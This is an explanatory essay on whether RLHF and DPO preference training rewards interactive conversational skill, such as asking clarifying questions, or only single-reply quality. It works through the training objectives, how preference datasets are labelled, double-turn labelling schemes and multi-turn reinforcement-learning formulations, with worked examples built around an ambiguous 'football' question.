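# Whether RLHF and DPO reward interactive skill or only the quality of single answers

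## How RLHF and DPO work, and what the single-turn claim says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Annotators compare replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, learns from the same kind of comparisons without the second model. Most recent chat assistants were trained with one or both. Critics object that this training rewards each reply on its own and ignores its effect on the rest of the conversation, so models answer when they should ask, check or coordinate.

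In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi asked several models, "Who is the highest paid football player?" (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, soccer players on about €200 million a year each. Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback on $55 million. Neither mentioned that the question had another reading. A model could instead have replied, "Do you mean soccer or American football?" That reply contains no answer and requires another message from the user, but it lets the model get the next reply right whichever sport the user meant. Whether preference training would favour the confident answer or the clarifying question depends largely on whether the judge sees that next reply.

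### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe for training assistants goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, one of which includes both collecting comparisons and training the reward model. Researchers had already used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on summarising text.

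The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. This step doesn't compare answers, but the model can still pick up habits from it. If the contractors answer unclear requests instead of asking for clarification, the model learns to do the same before any preference labels exist.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine replies by quality. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply and a less preferred one, and all the later steps build on these pairs.

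A reward model turns the pairs into a score. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. Fitting it takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a form equivalent to

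$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r^*(x,y_2)\, -\, r^*(x,y_1)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two replies to it, and $\succ$ means "preferred to". The term $r^*(x,y)$ is a hidden score that drives the labeller's choice, and $p^*$ is the probability that the labeller picks $y_1$. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Nobody can observe $r^*$, so the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights, learns an approximation by minimising

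$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the reply that won, and $y_l$ is the reply that lost. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the winner's score increases relative to the loser's.

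Last comes policy optimisation. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$. This time $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts, and the policy writes the replies. The first term is the average score of those replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures this distance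 as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the replies that the new policy writes, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy tends to produce text unlike anything the labellers saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

The policy that maximises this objective takes the reference probability of each reply, multiplies it by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As an invented example, suppose the fine-tuned model responds to the football question by asking for clarification one time in ten and naming a player otherwise. Suppose also that labellers prefer the named player to the clarifying question 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of answering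 rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the trained model asks about one time in 67. A fairly mild preference among labellers therefore becomes nearly a rule in the model. If labellers had favoured the clarifying question by the same margin, the model would ask 45% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment". The environment presents a customer's prompt, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends without a reply from the user. Leaving out later turns loses very little in summarisation, where the team found the method, because a summary rarely has a next turn, but a chat assistant's reply usually does. The method still spread, because labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

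### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

DPO starts from the form of the best policy just described and turns it around. If a policy $\pi_r$ is the best response to a reward $r$, the reward must satisfy

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible reply and far too expensive to compute. It does not have to be computed, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both and cancels. What remains is a score that the policy in training implies for each reply:

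$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The score is high when the policy makes a reply more probable than the reference policy does. Putting $s_\theta$ in the place of $r_\phi$ in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

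The other symbols are as defined above. Training makes the winning reply more probable and the losing reply less probable, both relative to the reference policy, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or generating replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues stress that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, so switching between the two does not by itself make training more or less single-turn. Neither formula includes any turns after the reply to $x$ or the reasons labellers preferred one reply to another.

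### Multi-turn history and multi-turn reward

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from the symbol $x$, which can stand for a whole conversation as well as a single question. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each dialogue ends in a pair of replies, with the preferred one labelled. As Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future*, training on such data usually treats everything up to the user's last message as $x$ and optimises only the final reply.

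A developer can therefore say truthfully that a model trained on multi-turn conversations, while a critic says just as truthfully that its training was single-turn. Imagine a transcript in which the user asks about the highest-paid football player, the assistant asks which sport, and the user says American football. The labelled pair comes next, and the reply naming Burrow wins. From this example the model learns to make use of a clarification once it has one. The question that obtained the clarification sits inside $x$ and earns nothing. (The earlier replies in $x$ also usually come from some other model, which causes a separate problem known as covariate shift.)

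Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn work, draw the same line for tests. In a static test the history is fixed in advance, and the model's reply has no effect on what comes next. In an interactive one, the next input depends on the reply:

$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, y_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $y_t$ is the model's reply, and $q_{t+1}$ is the user's next message, drawn from a probability distribution $P$ that describes how users react. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, is static. A good score on it is evidence that a model can follow a conversation, but only weak evidence that it can steer one. The corresponding question for training is whether the reward changes when $q_{t+1}$ and the turns after it change.

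### What interactive skill consists of

Interactive skill is behaviour whose value depends on what the other party does next. A clarifying question such as "soccer or American football?" is worthless if the user has already left. So is a follow-up question such as "what have you tried so far?", or an acknowledgement such as "so the deadline is Friday", which gives the user a chance to object. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) treats these as grounding acts, which build or check shared understanding. Interactive skill also includes repair, as when a user says "no, I meant the other file" and the model undoes the right piece of work, and coordination, as when two parties editing one document settle who changes what.

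A correct proof or a clean paragraph is different, because its quality can mostly be judged from the text itself. Interactive skill and the quality of single answers can conflict. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model may draft an introduction and then a conclusion that are each good on their own but do not belong to the same piece. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would have looked like less work but served the user better.

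The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of the skill, though. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarification, penalizes models for the turns they use. K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate there but still earned a strongly negative reward because it took too many turns to reach the answer. GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible reward for the dialogue as a whole.

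A little algebra shows when asking pays. Let $p$ be the chance that a direct answer fits what the user meant, $c_q$ the cost to the user of one clarifying exchange, and $c_w$ the cost of getting a wrong answer and having to correct it. If one question settles the matter, asking is better when

$$c_q < (1-p)\,c_w$$

If $p$ is 0.6, asking is better only when a wrong answer is more than two and a half times as bad as a question. A wrong answer about footballers' salaries may well not be that bad, because the user sees the wrong sport, says so, and gets the right name a moment later. A wrong response to a request to delete some files almost certainly is. A reward that covered the whole conversation would therefore still favour many direct answers, so answering an ambiguous request directly doesn't by itself show that a model lacks skill.

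### Three claims that travel as one

Critics who call RLHF single-turn may mean that its labels are single-turn, that its objective is, or that the resulting models behave as if only the next reply mattered. These are separate claims that need different evidence, but Wu and colleagues combine the last two when they write that RLHF rewards models for immediate responses, "reducing their incentive to seek clarification".

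The claim about labels is that the judge sees a reply and nothing after it. Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that this causes the problem, because annotators who cannot see where a clarifying question leads will prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. More recently, *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that labels from single sessions favour agreement and reassurance over longer-term outcomes. A pipeline's annotation guidelines, labelling interface and dataset format show whether it uses such labels. OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation of InstructGPT mention "football", the word from the opening example, and say it shouldn't mean American football. They also count asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is "too confusing". A labeller who followed them would probably have accepted GPT-4's answer and seen no need for a question.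 In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the judge instead compares two whole conversations, because only a full conversation reveals whether it reached its goal.

The claim about the objective is that a reply earns credit only for its own score, not for anything that happens later. Gao and colleagues call this the "root cause" of models' trouble with planning in long conversations. Training code or a detailed technical report would settle the claim by showing where an episode ends and whether a later outcome changes the credit for an earlier reply. The claim holds up well as a description of common practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers models up to mid-2026, Lambert writes that the horizon of RLHF is often a single step, though developers can use a longer one to model multi-turn tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking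 in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still begins with single-turn training, in which the model writes one response to a history from the dataset, before it moves to multi-turn training. However, the claim may not hold for current commercial models just because it holds for InstructGPT. Lambert notes that commercial models go through many rounds of training and that their developers have not released full details.

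The preference labels and the training objective can differ in whether they account for later turns, so both are worth checking. Zhang and colleagues had simulated users answer the clarifying question, and chose the winning first reply only after seeing the model's next reply. They then trained on these preferences with the ordinary DPO loss given above, which includes no later turn. Training with DPO is therefore not necessarily single-turn. Conversely, a developer could optimise over entire conversations but score each reply in isolation and add up the scores. Wu and colleagues point out that high scores at every turn need not produce a high final reward.

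The claim about behaviour needs to be tested on actual models and can't be inferred from the other two claims. A model might learn to ask good questions from its demonstrations, or from labellers who imagine the next turn and rate a sensible question highly. It might also fail to ask them for reasons unrelated to preferences. *ICPO* (2026) finds overconfident answers to underspecified requests after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct solutions and uses no preference labels. The most useful evidence compares versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training, as *Grounding Gaps* does to separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference optimisation.

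In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) kept the starting model, the judges and the scoring rubric fixed and varied only the simulated user that the assistant practised with. All the assistants in the main comparison were trained on rewards for whole conversations. In a study with 283 people, the assistant that practised with a language model told to play a user beat the starting model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant that practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages won 58% of the time. Win rates measure general preference, which is broader than interactive skill, but the result shows that training on rewards for whole conversations can still produce an assistant that people like no better than the starting model.

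## What preference labels reward when annotators see one reply at a time

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, came from live chats labelled by the users themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers ask a model for help with any task that could be done in text. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, and the team gathered roughly 118,000 on helpfulness. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

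The worker finds out where a reply leads only after choosing it. Suppose the worker picks the model's reply "soccer or American football?", answers it and gets the right name. The conversation yields two separate labels, one for the question and one for the answer. Nothing in the data links the answer's success to the question, and the rejected reply is never continued. Experience may partly make up for this, because about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data, and someone who has held that many chats probably has a fair idea of which questions lead to good answers.

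The written guidance also took later turns into account, telling workers to credit a reply that either helped directly or drew out information that would make helping easier later. It also warned against idle questions. In one example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and a sample reply calls the pets cute and asks for a description. The guidance marks the reply down because the assistant can start helping without that description.

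*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset from NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons made by annotators who were not the users. Its prompts come from public collections of chatbot conversations, with 3.5 turns of context on average. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one reply being much better to the other being much better, and compared only the last assistant turn.

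The earlier turns are partly artificial. To keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset, Wang and colleagues replaced the assistant's earlier replies with ones from other models but left the user's messages unchanged. A user's second message may therefore respond to an answer that the annotator never sees. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these conversations and found that unnatural ones were rare. Even so, the history is a poor record of how users react to the replies shown. If a substituted reply included the question "soccer or American football?", the user's next message would answer it only by chance, because the user never saw the question.

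In HelpSteer3, as in Anthropic's dataset, annotators judge one reply at a time, but the guidelines allow for later turns. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators may assume that the conversation continues, and a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. When a request is ambiguous, they should generally prefer the reply that addresses the ambiguity. But they should not tick the box for a missed ambiguity if the reply follows a natural reading of the request. For example, many people would call soccer a natural reading of "football".

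### What a label on the last reply can reward

Annotators can see much of a model's interactive skill in a single reply. They can see whether the third reply suggests roast chicken to a user who said in her first message that she is vegetarian, or whether the model switched files after the user said "no, I meant the other file". HelpSteer3's guidelines instruct annotators to look for contradictions and repetitions of earlier turns. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted workers' choices slightly better on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy was nearly constant. Labels on single replies can therefore teach a model to use what the user has told it and to take a correction.

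When annotators rate a clarifying question, they have to guess how the user would answer and whether the model would use that answer well. The label reflects that guess, which could be wrong in either direction. An annotator may undervalue a question that would have led to a better reply, or reward a sensible question from a model that would have ignored the answer.

A third kind of reply to the football question names Ronaldo for soccer and Burrow for American football. Its value doesn't depend on later turns, so an annotator who sees only one turn can reward it fully. Single-turn labels therefore favour replies that are useful immediately, which needn't be replies that presume one reading. For a short factual question, an immediately useful reply may be the best one anyway. Answering every reading stops working when each needs its own long answer, such as a program for each of six possible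 set-ups.

Labels can also fail to reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do, which matters in deciding whether to ask first. Bai and colleagues' interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply, but the team used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. Suppose a model can either delete some files or ask for confirmation first. Nine workers in ten want those files deleted and find the question tedious, but the tenth would lose a week's work. If all ten preferences are strong enough to count, the labels favour deleting by nine to one. This problem would remain even if every worker could see the rest of the conversation.

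### Questions in UltraFeedback

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* reports that in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred ones. That difference is far too large to be due to chance in a dataset of that size. The exact gap is a little uncertain, though, because the paper also gives 18.35% as the share for UltraFeedback as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the lower share among preferred replies. Questions were already scarce in the data used before preference training, since only 11.83% of samples in UltraChat, the demonstration data in the same experiments, had an assistant reply containing a question.

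The annotator here was GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the count is not direct evidence that people dislike being asked questions. The count also came from a simple search for any question in a reply. Besides clarifying questions such as "Which sport do you mean?", that search would also match "Is there anything else I can help with?", a rhetorical "So why does this matter?" and the ten questions of a quiz the user had requested. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of AI judges, uses finer categories, separating replies that ask a clarifying question without answering from replies that answer several interpretations of the prompt at once.

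Even a count limited to clarifying questions would leave other explanations open. Weaker models might ask more questions but lose because of their factual errors. Replies with questions might be shorter, or might come mostly in response to clear requests, where a judge is right to mark the question down. The mix of prompts can't explain the difference, because each preferred reply is paired with another reply to the same prompt. A convincing test would add or remove only a clarifying question in a given reply, and do this separately for ambiguous and clear requests.

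The size of the aversion is also uncertain. We can infer from the counts that when only one reply in a pair had a question, that reply won at most 43% of the time. The rate would be 43% if no pair had questions in both replies, and lower the more such pairs there were, so the disadvantage could be mild or severe.

The correlation can still do harm. If questions mostly appear in bad replies, a model trained on the labels may learn to ask fewer of them, even if no judge ever objected to a question. This is consistent with *Grounding Gaps*, which reports that as a model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, its use of grounding acts moved further from people's.

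### Double-turn labels

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the preference label by choosing the winning reply only after one more exchange. Human annotators could do this, but the experiments used simulated users instead.

1. Take a question for which several human annotators have supplied answers. Each distinct answer stands for one simulated user, who has that meaning in mind.
2. Sample six clarifying questions from a model already fine-tuned to ask them. When the aim is to teach a model whether to ask at all, add one direct answer.
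3. For each clarifying question, have a user simulator write each user's response, given the answer that the user expects.
4. Let an assistant model answer each user on the basis of that response.
5. Score the clarifying question by the share of users who got exactly the answer they expected. Score the direct answer by the share of users whom it satisfies as it stands.
6. Mark the higher-scoring reply as preferred. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

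In symbols, the score of a clarifying question $q$ is

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of simulated users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer the model gives that user after the clarification, and $\mathrm{EM}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two users ask who the highest-paid football player is, one expecting Ronaldo and the other Burrow. Answering "Ronaldo" outright satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly. If it then gets the American football answer wrong, the question scores only 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The label therefore depends on whether this model can use the clarification, which an annotator who sees only the question could hardly know.

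Keeping each user's verdict also matters, but many datasets reduce several annotators' ratings to one majority label, and HelpSteer3 discards a pair when its three closest ratings span more than two points. Wang and colleagues treat such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something. Some of it could just as well come from people reading an ambiguous request differently, and a clarifying question is most useful in those cases. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the question has an advantage because users mean different things by the same request.

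The tie rule is the only penalty for asking a question. If a question satisfies just one more user out of five than the direct answer does, it beats the direct answer, however little the other four wanted to be asked. In the earlier inequality, this sets the penalty for a question barely above zero.

#### What the labels changed

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets of short factual questions. NQ-Open contains real Google searches with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia, and AmbigQA adds the other possible readings of some of those questions, with their answers. The test set had 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 answers each on average. The base models were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

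The main comparison isolates the effect of the label because several versions of each model were trained with DPO on the same pairs of sampled clarifying questions and differed only in which question of a pair was labeled better. One version used labels from Starling-RM-7B, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, which judged the questions without seeing a later turn. Another used labels based on how probable the expected answers became after the user's response, and the double-turn version used the exact-match score. The table gives F1 on the full test set, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

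| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, probability of expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn exact match | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues put the advantage over standard preference labels at 4–5% in F1, though in the table it ranges from 4.4 to 5.6 points over the single-turn reward model. That model's labels did help Llama 2 on ambiguous questions, raising its score from 21.6 to 25.7. They barely changed Llama 3's score on those questions, and they lowered the scores of Llama 3 and Gemma on unambiguous ones.

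Every candidate in this comparison was a clarifying question, so the result shows only that looking one exchange ahead helps to pick the better question. The comparison didn't test the complaint that motivated the work, that a single-turn judge prefers answers over clarifying questions.

A separate set of models could either ask or answer. Double-turn training made them ask more often. Llama 2 went from 1.12 to 1.56 turns per question, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Zhang and colleagues report a 3% gain over existing methods in the accuracy of deciding when to ask. For Llama 2, the trained model was better than other methods at answering directly when a question was clear and its own answer was right, with 61.9% accuracy against 60.1% for the next best. But its decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a model that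 asked equally often but at random. A method that trained a separate model to make the decision reached 59.0%. Since about 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, a model that always asked would have scored about 60%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement with people's labels may be the wrong target, because a question is only worth asking if the model can answer better afterwards. Their model got a slightly higher F1 than the rival, 24.3 against 23.9, but a difference that small is weak support for a claim about judgement.

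A bigger doubt is that the simulator has the answer its user expects, while a real person asking who earns the most usually doesn't know it. Zhang and colleagues threw out test responses that contained the answer, but a hint such as "the one who moved to Saudi Arabia" would pass that filter. Clarification helped even on questions that people had labelled unambiguous, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when answering directly and 38.3 with double-turn labels. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general. But hints from a simulated user that has the answer could produce the same gain, in which case double-turn labels would reward questions that draw out hints.

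The setting is also narrow. The answers are a few words long, the model may ask only once, and it can't give the two-part reply that covers both sports. The best scores came from using one model to ask and another to answer. A single model doing both scored between 1.9 and 4.1 points lower.

Later methods also look beyond the question itself but score it differently. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses fixed scores. A model loses 2 points for answering too early, loses 0.8 for a question that misses every listed gap in the request, and earns 1 for a question that covers them all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the user's response raises the probability of the right answer under a frozen reference model. Other methods simulate longer conversations and reward the outcome.

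### Whether judges mark questions down

Researchers often blame raters for the shortage of clarifying questions without studying any raters. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a sample of AmbigQA. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards whatever annotators rate as helpful. That is plausible, but they did not examine annotators or a reward model, and a prompt that calls for an answer may itself discourage questions.

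Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It agreed with the intended choice 86% of the time but was confidently wrong on three examples. In all three, the better reply admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. On a question about American presidential elections, an authoritative account with the wrong number of electors scored far higher than a reply that said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. A clarifying question, like an admission of ignorance, leaves the request unanswered for now, but three examples can't show that reward models treat the two the same way.

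People seem to like being asked questions once they have seen the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then received a recommendation that followed their answers. Those who were asked questions were more satisfied and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Participants did not have to choose between a question and a finished answer side by side, as preference annotators do, so annotators could still rate questions lower.

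The same experiment suggests a problem with double-turn labels from people. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing a recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81) and were more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan they had been asked about (60%) than in a part they hadn't (43%). Some of this may be reasonable, because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users compare the final answer with a known correct one, so a pleasant exchange can't sway them. Human annotators who judged the completed exchange might reward a question even when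 the final answer was wrong.

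## How far ahead the training objective looks

Even accurate labels do little to improve the rest of a conversation if training credits each reply only with its own label. To decide what to credit a reply for, researchers treat the conversation as a Markov decision process, the usual reinforcement learning model for a series of choices with uncertain results. Gao and colleagues define this process in much the same way as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does.

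The state is the transcript $h_t$, which ends with the user's latest message, and the action is the model's whole reply $y_t$. As before, the user's next message $q_{t+1}$ is a random draw from $P(\cdot\mid h_t,y_t)$. It extends the transcript to $h_{t+1}=(h_t,y_t,q_{t+1})$. After $T$ replies and a closing message from the user, which may be silence, the whole conversation earns one reward, $R(h_{T+1})$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward:

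$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[R(h_{T+1})\big]$$

The average covers both the model's replies and the user's messages. Training holds $P$ fixed, and this choice is harder to defend when a partner reinterprets what the model says.

The Q-value of a reply, $Q^\pi(h_t,y_t)$, is the average final reward if the model gives that reply now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The value of a transcript, $V^\pi(h_t)$, is the average Q-value of the replies $\pi$ would give at that point. Only the user's message comes between one reply and the next, so $Q^\pi(h_t,y_t)$ is also the average of $V^\pi(h_{t+1})$ over the messages the user might send.

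### RLHF and DPO as the one-step case

If $T$ is 1 and the closing message drops out, $J$ becomes the average of $r(x,y)$, which is the reward term in the RLHF objective. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the model sees a context, acts once and receives a reward. A multi-turn dataset fits the same form if the earlier turns are included in the prompt $x$. In either case, $P$ no longer appears in the objective, so with the same scores, training would produce the same model however users reacted to its replies.

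A pipeline can train on every reply in a conversation and still optimize each one only for its immediate reward. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that treating each turn as a separate bandit problem is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0. For multi-turn chat, they call this "an unexplained decision". Wu and colleagues allow intermediate horizons by simulating up to $w$ further turns before they score a reply, with $w=0$ as the immediate-reward case.

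Descriptions of RLHF as sequential decision-making or multi-step reinforcement learning can mislead, because the steps may all fall within one reply. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a model with PPO, it picked one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a reward of 0 until the last token. The user sends no message during this process, and Knox and colleagues explain that all those tokens form a single action in the conversation.

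### Covariate shift

One-step training usually takes its conversation histories from a dataset, so another model wrote the earlier replies. In use, the trained model has to continue from its own replies, a mismatch called covariate shift. Suppose the assistant in the dataset often asks "soccer or American football?" The model is then trained many times on how to use the user's answer. If it never asks the question itself, that training goes unused, and it instead receives messages like "no, I meant American football", which are rare in the dataset.

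Covariate shift and a short horizon are separate problems, because a model can train on its own conversations and still get credit only for the immediate reply. Gao and colleagues compared three versions of DPO that all trained only the last reply but took their text from different sources. Each model then held five-turn conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the starting model, Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

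| Source of the training text | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories and replies from the dataset | 51.2 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Histories from the dataset, replies from the model | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| Histories and replies from the model | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |

Training the model on conversation histories containing its own replies made almost no difference to the score at the first turn, when there are no earlier replies, but added 3.6 points by the fifth. Covariate shift would produce this pattern. With 500 test conversations, a difference of this size could be chance, but the same change added 3.6 and 9.4 points at the fifth turn for two other training methods.

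Gao and colleagues also blame covariate shift for models' failure to ask about missing information. Covariate shift can explain why a model handles the consequences of its own guesses badly, but it explains less well why the model guesses in the first place, since an ambiguous opening message looks the same in training and in use.

To remove the shift, the model has to produce its own histories, which requires a conversation partner, and in training that partner is usually a simulator. Suh and colleagues note that single-turn training keeps real conversation histories, whereas a simulator keeps at most the user's first message and invents the rest.

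### Ask or answer: a worked example

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Once the conversation makes clear which one the user intends, the model's answer is right 90% of the time. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each extra exchange subtracts 0.1.

If the model asks, the user names the meaning and the model answers. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

If the model answers at once, it picks the right meaning half the time and is then right 90% of the time, which contributes 0.45. The other half of users get an answer to a question they didn't ask. Let $p_c$ be the chance that such a user corrects the model. The correction costs one exchange and the new answer is right 90% of the time, so these conversations are worth 0.8. A misunderstood user who doesn't correct the model leaves with nothing. Answering at once is worth

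$$0.45 + 0.5\times p_c\times 0.8 \;=\; 0.45+0.4\,p_c$$

By the earlier inequality, with $c_q = 0.1$ and $c_w = 0.9-0.8\,p_c$, asking is better if $p_c$ is below 0.875. Asking is ahead by 0.35 if misunderstood users never correct the model, and answering is ahead by only 0.05 if they always do, so a developer who doesn't know $p_c$ would do better to have the model ask. But if the penalty for each exchange were 0.3, asking would be better only for $p_c$ below 0.5.

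The value of $p_c$ is high for the football question but varies a great deal between tasks. Someone who asked how many tablets to take may have no way of telling that the model assumed the wrong strength. If the model deletes the wrong files, the user will certainly complain, but too late, so the case is like one where $p_c$ is 0.

A single-turn score is assigned before the user reacts, so it can't vary with $p_c$, the chance that the user objects. Suppose the score is the chance that the reply itself contains the right answer. Answering then scores 0.45 and asking a clarifying question scores 0, so answering ranks higher whether users always object or never do. A judge who liked clarifying questions could reverse the ranking, but the reversed ranking would also hold for every $p_c$. Annotators can account for $p_c$ only by guessing it.

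The double-turn labels of Zhang and colleagues cover one more exchange but still omit $p_c$, because their scheme treats a direct answer as the end of the conversation. This amounts to assuming that misunderstood users never correct the model. In this example, the question would score 0.9 and the answer 0.45. The question would still score higher if 95% of misunderstood users corrected the model, even though answering at once would then be slightly better.

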